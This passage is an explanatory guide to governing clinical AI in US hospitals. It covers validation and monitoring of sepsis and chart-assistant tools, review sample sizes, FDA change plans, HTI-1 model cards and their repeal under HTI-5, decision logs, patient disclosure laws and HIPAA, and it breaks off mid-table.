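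Searching a tool's inputs can also miss a harmful tool. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that chose patients for extra help. It did not use race as an input, but it used predicted spending as a stand-in for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The general ban in the regulation's first part still applies to such a tool, but to discover the problem, a hospital would have to compare results between groups as well as check the inputs.

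Hospitals have had to comply with the duties to identify and mitigate since 1 May 2025. Shortly before that deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that federal priorities were changing and that several online compliance resources had disappeared. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Those parts did not include Section 92.210, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

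A change in July 2026 may matter more. HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under its rules for Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Under disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. HHS will now use statistical gaps only alongside other evidence of intentional discrimination. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers.

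How this affects decision support is unsettled. The July rule does not amend section 92.210, but Section 1557 relies on Title VI's enforcement mechanisms for race. According to an article from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, Section 1557 itself follows the disparate-impact model. HHS now seems unlikely to pursue a hospital merely because a tool works less well for one racial group. But the duties to identify and mitigate don't mention intent, and a hospital that measured a gap and ignored it would find it harder to argue that the gap was accidental.

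### What the accuracy figures mean

Vendors usually describe an alert by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. But a nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

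Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of patients have the condition. Among 1,000 patients, the results would look like this:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, a PPV of 14%. The tool wrongly flags just a tenth of healthy patients, but there are 49 times as many of them as there are sick ones. In general, with prevalence *p*, the share of patients who have the condition:

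PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

In an intensive care unit where 10% of patients have the condition, the same tool would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 47%. The PPV a vendor reports therefore applies only to places with a similar prevalence.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. This tool classifies 898 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly.

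A positive predictive value (PPV) of 14% means that about one in seven alerts is correct. That can be acceptable if a nurse can check each alert in two minutes and the condition kills quickly, but it would be far too low if each alert led to an invasive test.

### A test on past patients

Analysts test the tool on consecutive past admissions, including patients who never developed the condition it predicts. They give it only the information staff had when it would have made each prediction. This is easy to get wrong. For example, if the data include an antibiotic order that a doctor wrote because she already suspected an infection, the tool will seem to have predicted the infection when it was relying on her suspicion.

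Someone also has to establish each patient's actual diagnosis without looking at the tool's score. Billing codes are quick to use but unreliable for conditions such as sepsis, so clinicians should check at least a sample of the charts. The analysts can then calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the threshold the hospital plans to use, both overall and for each main group of patients.

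A chart assistant needs a different test set. Clinicians write questions they would really ask, work out the answers from the full record, and compare them with the assistant's. The set should include awkward cases, such as a drug that appears only in a scanned letter, or a question whose answer isn't in the record. The hospital should run each question several times, because the assistant's answer may vary.

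The best-known lesson in local testing comes from a sepsis model made by Epic, whose record system more than half of US hospitals use. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test.

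*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics, but the model identified only 183 such patients, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

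*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), another Michigan study, showed how much a model's measured accuracy depends on when its predictions are made. The AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for those made before clinicians had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from information that doctors' own actions had already added to the record.

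These figures describe the original model. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled it, changing its inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The rules have changed too. The FDA's 2022 guidance, like its 2026 replacement, treats a sepsis alarm as a device, and in 2024 the agency authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The 2021 results don't show whether a newer version has the same faults, so a hospital choosing a sepsis tool now has to test the version it will run.

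### A silent run and a limited launch

Past records are tidier than live ones and can hide delays in the data. A blood result stamped 9:00 may not have reached the record until 11:00, so a tool that looked prompt when tested on past records may be two hours late in use. In a silent run, the tool receives live data, and analysts store its outputs where the treating staff can't see them. CHAI places this "prospective, silent evaluation" after local validation and before a small pilot.

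The run should last until the hospital has seen enough cases of the condition to estimate the tool's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 80%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 20 cases and about 8 points with 100. At a prevalence of 2%, collecting 100 cases takes 5,000 patients. The run will also show how many alerts each ward would receive in a shift, which may determine whether the nurses can cope.

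A silent run raises an ethical problem, because the tool may correctly flag a deteriorating patient while nobody sees the alert. The usual defence is that these patients receive the same care they would have without the tool, and that staff shouldn't act on an unvalidated score. That defence weakens as good results accumulate, so the hospital should set an end date for the run in advance.

A question-answering tool can't run silently in quite the same way, since it does nothing until someone types a question. The hospital can instead collect questions from clinicians during their normal work, run them through the tool in the background, and have someone check the answers against the record.

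The limited launch tests whether staff understand the output and act on it usefully. CHAI recommends a small pilot to assess real-world impact and adoption, with training in how to report problems. The hospital should compare the pilot wards with similar wards that don't yet have the tool, because sepsis deaths might fall in winter and spring for reasons unrelated to it. If the hospital plans to introduce the tool everywhere, it can choose the order of the wards at random, which makes the comparison much fairer with little extra work.

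### What to monitor after launch

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because patients, practice, data or the model have changed. Some drift appears in the inputs, such as when a laboratory switches to a different test or unit, a new clinic brings in younger patients, or a revised form leaves a field empty that the tool depends on. Analysts can catch this within days, without waiting for patient outcomes, by tracking how often each input is missing and how its typical values compare with those in the silent run.

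Drift in outcomes takes longer to detect. The inputs may look the same while their relation to the outcome has changed, for example because a new treatment has halved the risk for patients who used to do badly. The hospital has to compare predictions with results to find this. If the tool gave last quarter's patients an average risk of 2% but 3% of them had the event, its scores were too low. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks but varied from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. Some variation of this kind is chance, so a committee that reacts to every dip will waste effort.

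A hospital can also measure the wrong thing. IHI warns that a model can become noise to clinicians even though the algorithm hasn't failed, because the metric doesn't reflect how they use it. For example, an analyst might count a sepsis alert as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any time during a two-week stay, but the nurse who received it needed to know about the next few hours.

**Free-text answers.** A language model's answers have no single outcome to compare them with, so clinicians have to read a sample. Each reviewer needs the full record and a short scale that separates harmless slips from errors that could injure someone. Two reviewers should grade some of the same answers independently, because a rise in errors may only mean that a stricter reviewer has joined. Most of the sample should be random, with extra answers from the riskiest kinds of question. An overall average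 can obscure large differences between types of question. The same review mentions a voice-based monitoring system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatments.

**Subgroups.** The hospital should break down the main measures by age, sex, race, language and disability where it holds the data. The Joint Commission and CHAI give the example of a tool that was built with data from young, healthy patients and performs worse for older ones. They recommend checking for bias before launch and during use.

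Monitoring should also cover the clinicians whose judgement is supposed to keep the output advisory, to check whether their review has become a formality.

- Clinicians accept almost everything, and reject far fewer outputs than sampling shows to be wrong.
- They accept too quickly. Most people need about two minutes to read 500 words, so a doctor who signs a 500-word summary after eight seconds hasn't read it. Times need some care, because she may have read the chart before opening the summary.
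- They miss planted errors. If staff catch 8 of 20 errors that the hospital has planted, their true catch rate is probably somewhere between 20% and 65%. That is imprecise but quite enough to show a problem. Planted errors belong in simulated records, or behind a safeguard that removes them before they can affect care, and staff should know that the hospital uses them.

### How many outputs to check

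Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors may still be above zero, but the hospital can be 95% confident that it is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* answers without a serious error is 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such answers.

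The 1% limit holds only if the reviewers recognise every serious error they read. If they recognise 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

Detecting a change takes more work. To compare an error rate of *p*₁ in one period with *p*₂ in the next, the number of outputs to review in each period is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance ("80% power") of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires roughly 1,140 outputs per period. The table shows other cases and the reviewers' time, assuming four minutes per output.

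| Rise in the error rate | Outputs per period | Reviewers' time per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 3,820 | 255 hours |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 | 76 hours |
| 2% to 6% | about 370 | 25 hours |
| 2% to 8% | about 200 | 14 hours |

A hospital that reviews 100 answers a month would need almost a year of reviews before a change and almost another year after it to reliably detect a doubling of the error rate. Sampled review is therefore a good way to establish that a tool is broadly safe, but a slow way to detect that it has got worse. Hospitals also need to track missing inputs, sudden changes in the number of alerts, and complaints from staff, which can reveal problems sooner.

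The shortage of data is worse for small subgroups of patients. If 5% of patients need an interpreter, a random sample of 1,140 outputs will include about 57 for those patients. Even if none of the 57 contains a serious error, the serious error rate for those patients could be as high as 5%. Sampling more heavily from small groups and pooling their results over longer periods would reduce this uncertainty.

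Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A hospital that tests one measure every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false signal in a year, and the chance is higher for a typical hospital, which has several tools and many measures. A single bad month should usually prompt an investigation, but pausing the tool should require a large or confirmed change. The thresholds below are only illustrative, since neither the Joint Commission nor CHAI prescribes any.

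| Measure | Investigate if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | the share doubles | a key input stops arriving |
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | 25% above or below the silent run | twice or half the silent run |
| Serious errors in sampled answers | above 2% | above 4%, or one contributes to serious harm |
| Sensitivity in a subgroup | 10 points below the overall figure | 20 points below, confirmed in a larger sample |
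| Planted errors caught | below 60% | below 40% |

After a pause, the committee can restart the tool, have it changed or withdraw it. It should withdraw the tool if nobody can find or fix the cause of the problem, or if the tool works as designed but has brought no benefit. CHAI recommends setting retirement criteria early, before a ward comes to depend on the tool.

### Why an alert that works can look inaccurate

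Suppose the tool that raised 114 alerts among 1,000 patients, 16 of them true, predicts cardiac arrest, and that staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 16 arrests. Only 8 of the 114 flagged patients then have an arrest, so the measured PPV falls from 14% to 7%. Measured sensitivity also falls, from 80% to 67%, because 12 patients now have an arrest, the 8 who were flagged and the 4 the tool missed. If staff had prevented all 16 arrests, both figures would be zero.

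A committee that looked only at these numbers might withdraw a tool that was saving lives. A developer who retrained the model on the new records could do more harm, because the model would learn that patients with the most alarming signs usually survive and would stop flagging them.

The error can also make a tool appear more accurate than it is. For example, a sepsis alert prompts blood tests, which uncover mild infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

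The silent run avoids this problem because it measured the tool before anyone could act on its alerts. The hospital can also track the overall rate of events. In the example, arrests fell from 20 to 12 per 1,000 patients, a change that no measure of accuracy would show. Comparing wards with and without the tool helps rule out other causes. The most reliable method is to withhold a random share of alerts and compare outcomes, but this is defensible only while real doubt remains about whether the alerts help, and it needs approval from an ethics committee.

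### When the developer changes the tool

A tool may change after it has passed its tests. Ordinarily, the maker of a device needs the FDA's agreement before making a significant change. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

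FDA guidance on AI devices, finalized in December 2024, recommends that a maker's plan for changing a device have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, and states the performance the updated model must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A plan for a sepsis tool might let the maker retrain it every year on data from new hospitals, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test cases stays above 80%. The plan could not cover a change that gave the tool a new intended use.

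This lets makers fix a known weakness without waiting for a review. It also means that a cleared device can change without a new FDA decision, and an update that improves a model on average can still make it worse for one hospital's patients. Makers of non-device software can change it at any time. In both cases, the hospital should insist on a contract that requires notice of each new version, and should keep its original test cases to rerun before the update goes live. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend a clear channel for vendors to report changes that might call for an unplanned check, but a hospital that runs its own model has no vendor to report them.

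### Reporting failures

Federal law requires a hospital to report when a device may have killed or seriously injured a patient. Under 21 CFR Part 803, it must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning of information that reasonably suggests a device caused or contributed to it. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. It must also send the FDA a yearly summary of these reports. The same rules apply to nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres, but not to doctors' offices. They cover harm from mistakes in using a device. Reporting malfunctions that hurt nobody is voluntary.

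The duty depends on somebody connecting the harm to the software. If a sepsis tool fails to raise an alert and the patient dies, the staff will see a late diagnosis, with nothing on the screen to show that a device was involved. A simple remedy is to add a question to the hospital's incident form about whether any AI tool gave advice, or should have.

Part 803 does not apply to non-device CDS. If the man in the lumbar puncture case had bled around his spine, and the chart assistant was not legally a device, the hospital would have had no duty to tell the FDA or the maker. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend treating such events, including near misses, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update, like any other patient safety event. The hospital would record them internally and, where appropriate, share the details without names through a Patient Safety Organization,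 a federally listed body that collects confidential reports from many providers. CHAI was also planning a registry for such reports.

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that new requirements could stifle innovation and that hospitals will share more if nobody can identify them. Confidentiality probably encourages candour. But a voluntary system collects only the reports that busy people choose to send, and it rarely records how often the tool was used without trouble, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. A fault in non-device software could therefore recur in many hospitals before anyone recognised the pattern.

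### How many hospitals test and monitor

National figures come from surveys in which hospitals report their own practices. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports the following figures as shares of hospitals that use machine learning.

| Activity | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy for most or all models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Evaluated bias for most or all models | 45% | 56.9% |
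| Evaluated and monitored after launch | not reported | 58.1% |

The trend is encouraging, but in 2024 more than four in ten of these hospitals did not monitor their models after launch. The lack of monitoring would matter more if the FDA pursued its idea of accepting less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

The figures probably overstate how thoroughly hospitals evaluate their AI. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, one such survey defines local evaluation by the proportion of predictive AI that hospitals say they have evaluated with their own data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after launch. A hospital that checked each model once on a few dozen patients could give the same answer as one that ran a six-month silent trial. The question also covers only predictive AI. By 2025, according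 to Richwine and colleagues, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, and 26% to 34% used it to summarise charts for handovers or transfers or to write discharge summaries. No comparable national figure exists for the evaluation of those tools, whose errors only a clinician reading the text can find.

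## What has to be documented

A committee choosing a tool, an investigator reconstructing an error and a patient wondering who wrote a message each need a different document.

| Record | Written by | Read by | Used to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | The developer, with the hospital's own test results added | Purchasers, the AI committee, safety staff | Decide whether and where to use the tool |
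| Case-level record | Mostly the software; the clinician adds a reason | Quality staff, investigators, sometimes lawyers | Reconstruct one decision, and measure review across many |
| Patient notice | The hospital or practitioner | The patient | Know that AI played a part and how to reach a person |

The main federal requirement for model documentation ends on 28 December 2026. No general federal rule lists what a hospital must save about a single AI suggestion, and state law mostly governs notice to patients.

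### What a model card contains

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the certification programme for electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of them had it in 2021, according to the Federal Register (2025). Through this programme, ONC issued a rule known as HTI-1 in January 2024. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of certified software that comes with a predictive tool to supply 31 facts about the tool. The rule's term for these facts is "source attributes", and most people call the whole set a model card.

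The regulation, which ONC reproduces in *Decision support interventions* (2025), covers:

- who developed the tool, who paid for it and what kind of output it gives
- its intended use, patients and users, and whether it is meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management
- uses the developer warns against, and known risks and limitations
- which patients the training data included and excluded, how well they represent the intended patients, and whether the inputs include characteristics such as race, language, sex or date of birth
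- what the developer did to make the output fair
- who tested the tool on outside data, and how
- how well it performed, and any studies of its effect on patients
- how often the developer checks, updates and corrects it.

The entry on the tool's role in decisions comes close to covering whether the output is advisory. But the developer fills it in, so the entry is evidence only of intended use.

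A developer could also leave some entries empty. HTI-1 did not require external validation, and if nobody had done any, the software only had to indicate that the information was missing. An empty entry can still help a purchaser. A card with nothing under external validation might have made some hospitals hesitate before adopting Epic's original sepsis model.

The hospital sees the card inside its record software. The regulation requires access for "a limited set of identified users", but it doesn't require access for everyone on the ward. Those users can also revise the entries (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024), so a hospital can put its own test results beside the developer's. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools and publish information on how they did so.

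### Which tools have no card

Whether a tool needs a card depends on who supplies it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* interprets the rule as covering any predictive tool that a certified developer explicitly offers its customers as part of its product, even if another company built the tool. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability* says language models are probably covered when a certified developer supplies them to support decisions.

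The rule does not cover tools that hospitals develop or install themselves outside the certified product, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes. ONC first proposed to cover every predictive tool that certified software "enables or interfaces with", but narrowed the scope after developers and others objected that it was too broad. Whatever its status under device law, the chart assistant from earlier sections therefore needs a card if it comes with the record system, but not if the hospital buys it separately or builds it on a downloaded model.

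### Why the federal requirement is ending

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after model cards became mandatory, ONC proposed to abolish them. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. The version ONC finalised on 26 October 2026 removes 14 and revises seven. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as stopping well short of the overhaul ONC first planned. The final rule still abolishes the cards, removing both the source attributes and the developers' duty to manage risk, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

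When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The reasons in the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

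A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers, because hospَital governance, procurement and safety teams are the people who need them. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they can reveal a tool's potential for bias, for example by describing the patients in its training data.

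There is little evidence on how much the cards are used. ONC's observation of low use by clinicians is plausible, since a doctor seeing a patient won't read 31 entries about a risk score. But the regulation only required access for a limited set of users, so low use at the bedside was predictable and is weak evidence about whether committees found the cards helpful. Neither side seems to have counted how often committees opened them. The national survey figures on local testing don't answer the question either, because the latest are from 2024, before the cards were mandatory. ONC therefore had a good case for keeping the card off the clinician's screen, but a weaker one for dropping the requirement to produce it.

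The estimated saving of $1.55 billion doesn't help much, because it covers the whole rule and not just the cards.

ONC's appeal to other regulators leaves a gap, because the FDA does not check before sale whether makers of non-device CDS have followed its disclosure list. The nondiscrimination rule makes the hospital responsible for finding tools that use inputs such as race or sex, and the card was the obvious place to look. From 28 December the hospital will still have that duty but may have less information to help meet it.

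Some developers may keep the cards anyway. When ONC proposed to drop its requirement for a list of patients' implanted devices, it reasoned that developers would not remove a function their customers wanted, and the same could be true here. But a card is only useful if someone keeps it current, which costs money every time the model changes.

*Nonalgorithmic* advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with each model update. A large health system can probably insist on this. A rural clinic with little bargaining power might do better to ask only for essentials such as the inputs, the excluded patients, outside test results and notice of changes. Hospitals that have cards now should save copies before the end of December so they can later compare what the developer promised with what the tool did.

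### The record of a single decision

The hospital needs a record of each use of the tool, because a model card can't show what output a particular doctor saw. The record needs to contain the output as it appeared, the tool's version, the inputs, the time, and what the clinician did and why. The table gives two invented entries for the chart assistant.

| Field | Accepted suggestion | Rejected suggestion |
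|---|---|---|
| Patient and user | Patient 0417; Dr A, general ward | Patient 0932; Dr B, outpatient clinic |
| Time shown | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 | 3 December 2026, 15:16:40 |
| Version | Assistant 4.2; language model of 3 October; instructions v17 | Assistant 4.2; language model of 3 October; instructions v17 |
| Request | Any past reaction to contrast dye | Antibiotic options for an uncomplicated urinary infection |
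| Inputs | Allergy list, CT note of 12 March 2019. Not read: three scanned letters | Symptoms, urine test, allergy and medication lists. Not read: prescriptions from other clinics |
| Output as shown | Hives after CT contrast in 2019, with link to the note | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for three days, with link to a guideline |
| Action | Opened the note; accepted at 10:43:02 | Rejected at 15:17:25; prescribed nitrofurantoin |
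| Reason | Note agrees, and patient remembers the reaction | Patient takes methotrexate from a rheumatology clinic, missing from our list; dangerous combination |

Without the last line of the rejected entry, the doctor would appear to have overruled a guideline for no reason. The hospital also learns from that line that the assistant has no access to records of drugs prescribed elsewhere, a fault the hospital can fix for every other patient.

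The software has to save the exact output because it may be impossible to reproduce. A language model's answers vary, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. The recorded version has to cover both the underlying model and the developer's instructions to it, since a change in either can change the answer. The inputs also need a timestamp. Without one, if a pharmacist adds methotrexate to the medication list the day after the assistant answers, an investigator who opens the chart a month later will wonder why the assistant missed it.

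The software can fill in every field except the doctor's reason for accepting or rejecting a suggestion. If typing a reason takes 10 seconds, a doctor who sees 60 suggestions a day would spend 10 minutes a day on reasons alone. Asking only when she rejects a suggestion would take less time, but it makes rejecting slower than accepting, which encourages a hurried doctor to accept. A hospital could make the reason optional for most outputs and ask for one after a random sample of both acceptances and rejections.

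An entry marked "accepted" doesn't prove that anyone judged the output. Dr A's entry is better evidence than most, because it shows she opened the original note and took 55 seconds.

Existing record systems capture some of this. HIMSS lists the feedback that certified software must be able to export: the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment. But the regulation requires this only for rule-based decision support, and the list omits the output's wording, the model version and the inputs. Certified systems also keep audit logs of who opened or changed a patient's record, but an entry showing that a doctor opened a chart doesn't show what the assistant recommended. ONC proposed dropping the criteria for these logs along with its other privacy and security criteria, although ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) offered the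 alternative of keeping some audit criteria to help detect fraud. According to Pennic, the final rule preserved the basic privacy and security requirements, so the audit log criteria apparently remain.

The EU's AI Act goes further. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For medical devices, these duties and the Act's oversight duties start in August 2028. The Act lets the provider decide much of what the logs contain, and it does not require them to include a clinician's reason for a decision.

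### Whether to keep rejected suggestions

A hospital has to record the suggestions clinicians reject as well as those they accept, or it can't tell whether their review works. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and clinicians reject 100, including 15 of the wrong ones. From the full log, a reviewer can work out that clinicians caught 75% of the errors and rejected 85 sound suggestions. If the hospital kept only the 900 accepted suggestions, the reviewer could find the five missed errors, but not the share caught or the number of sound suggestions rejected.

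Medicare's WISeR trial, in which companies use AI to help screen treatment requests, shows what such records can reveal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for documents about the trial and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI had not, which nobody could have calculated from the final decisions alone.

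Recording why a suggestion was rejected also helps when the clinician was right. If the patient with the urinary infection complains that Dr B ignored a guideline, a reason written within a minute of the decision is far more convincing than one recalled two years later.

The simplest objection to recording rejected suggestions is that they make the medical record harder to read, and a tired colleague might mistake one for a finding. An AI assistant that searches the chart may also retrieve a rejected suggestion that sepsis is likely and later present it as part of the patient's history.

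Lawyers also worry that a log could be used as evidence against a doctor. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and a log might show that the software named the right diagnosis and the doctor dismissed it. Doctors who know this may accept suggestions they doubt, because nobody will ask them to justify agreeing with the computer. But a hospital that keeps no log would lose the entries that help its case, and a court may penalise a hospital that deletes records once it expects a lawsuit.

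The log is also a second store of sensitive health information, which an intruder could steal and HIPAA may cover. It can contain things the chart doesn't, such as a doctor's question about whether a patient's injuries suggest abuse.

Most of these objections are about where the hospital keeps rejected suggestions and for how long, so they don't justify discarding the suggestions at once. A separate log, open only to quality staff and investigators, keeps the chart readable and prevents the assistant from citing its own earlier suggestions. The hospital can store links to the inputs instead of copies, and delete entries on a schedule it sets before any dispute arises. It can also promise staff that it won't use rejection counts in appraisals, but it can't promise how a court would use them. A few rejections belong in the chart. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis warning because she thinks a blood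 transfusion caused the fever, the night team needs to know about the warning and her reason for dismissing it.

### Telling the patient

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their health. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain clearly how to reach a person. The statement goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on display throughout an online chat or video, and is spoken at the start and end of a phone call. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

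Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A decent argument for this exemption is that a doctor who has properly read a draft and agrees with it has made it her own, as she would a letter her secretary typed, and that patients who see an AI label on every message will soon stop noticing it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a clinician review messages before patients receive them.

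A clinic can claim the exemption for a hasty review as easily as for a careful one, because the law doesn't define review, set a minimum time or require any record that a review took place. If a clinic sends 200 AI-drafted replies a day, reviewing them takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds each, but only about 17 minutes at five seconds each. A doctor can't read a long message in five seconds, so the clinic would arguably be breaking the law, but a regulator could establish that only from a record of when the doctor opened each draft and when she sent it.

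The patient's own check might also help catch a mistake. She may look twice at an unfamiliar drug name if she knows that software drafted the message, but she probably won't if she believes her doctor wrote it.

Google's g-AMIE would have to show the notice on screen during its live interview with the patient, because no clinician reads its replies before the patient does. The exemption would cover the diagnosis and plan that follow, because a doctor approves them first. AB 3030 wouldn't apply to the lumbar puncture case, because the assistant's answer went to the doctor, not the patient.

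Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in care, even if a clinician reviews its output. SB 1188 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients, but doesn't specify when or how. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when a provider uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must tell the patient no later than the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The health care paragraph refers back to a general duty in the same section that applies to government agencies, so it is not entirely clear how far the paragraph applies to private practices, or whether it covers software that the patient never interacts with.

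A Texas clinic can probably meet both laws with a sentence in its registration forms. This gives the clinic no incentive to skimp on review, but it tells the patient only that her doctors use AI, not that AI suggested her antibiotic. California's notice is more useful because it is attached to the message it describes, but messages that a clinician has reviewed don't carry it.

EU privacy law creates a similar incentive. Under the GDPR, a hospital must tell patients about decisions covered by Article 22 and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. That duty doesn't arise if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so a hospital has less to disclose if it can describe its staff as reviewers.

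A hospital can tell patients more than these laws require. A message that ends "drafted with AI and checked by Dr Lee" discloses the use of AI and names the person responsible, and the line takes almost no effort to add. The hospital should add it only if its records show that Dr Lee opened the draft and had time to read it.

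## Running a model on the hospital's own computers under HIPAA

If a chart assistant runs in a vendor's cloud, patients' information passes through another company's computers, so some hospitals prefer an on-premises model, which runs on computers they control. Open-weight models make this easier, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model without contacting the company that made it.

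If a hospital runs a model on its own computers, it may not need to disclose patient information to an outside company. Most of its other duties under HIPAA stay the same, and some become harder because no vendor shares the work.

### What HIPAA covers

HIPAA protects identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, known as protected health information (PHI). Its Privacy Rule limits how an organisation may use PHI internally and disclose it to others. Its Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic PHI, and its Breach Notification Rule determines whom the organisation must tell after a breach.

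None of these rules requires a model to be accurate or a clinician to review its output. The Security Rule has an integrity standard, but eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* defines it as protecting PHI from improper alteration or destruction. If the doctor in the lumbar puncture case was authorised to see the chart and the server was secure, the assistant's dangerous answer did not break any HIPAA rule.

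HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates* defines a covered entity as a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts health data between formats, or a health care provider that sends information electronically in certain standard transactions. Those transactions include insurance claims, so nearly every hospital qualifies. A business associate is an outside party that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI on a covered entity's behalf, as quoted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*. The definition also covers subcontractors, according to NIST's *business associate*, so it can include an AI vendor's cloud provider.

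Supplying software doesn't by itself make a company a business associate. HHS says a vendor becomes one if it needs access to protected health information (PHI) to provide its service, for example because it hosts the software or sees patient information while troubleshooting. The developer of an open-weight model that a hospital downloads and runs without the developer's involvement receives no PHI, so it isn't a business associate.

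### Three arrangements compared

Suppose a hospital can run the same chart assistant in a vendor's cloud, on its own server with remote support from the vendor, or on its own server with an open-weight model and no outside access.

| Duty | Vendor's cloud | Own server, vendor's remote support | Open-weight model, no outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associate contract | Needed before the vendor receives PHI | Needed if support staff can reach PHI | Not needed |
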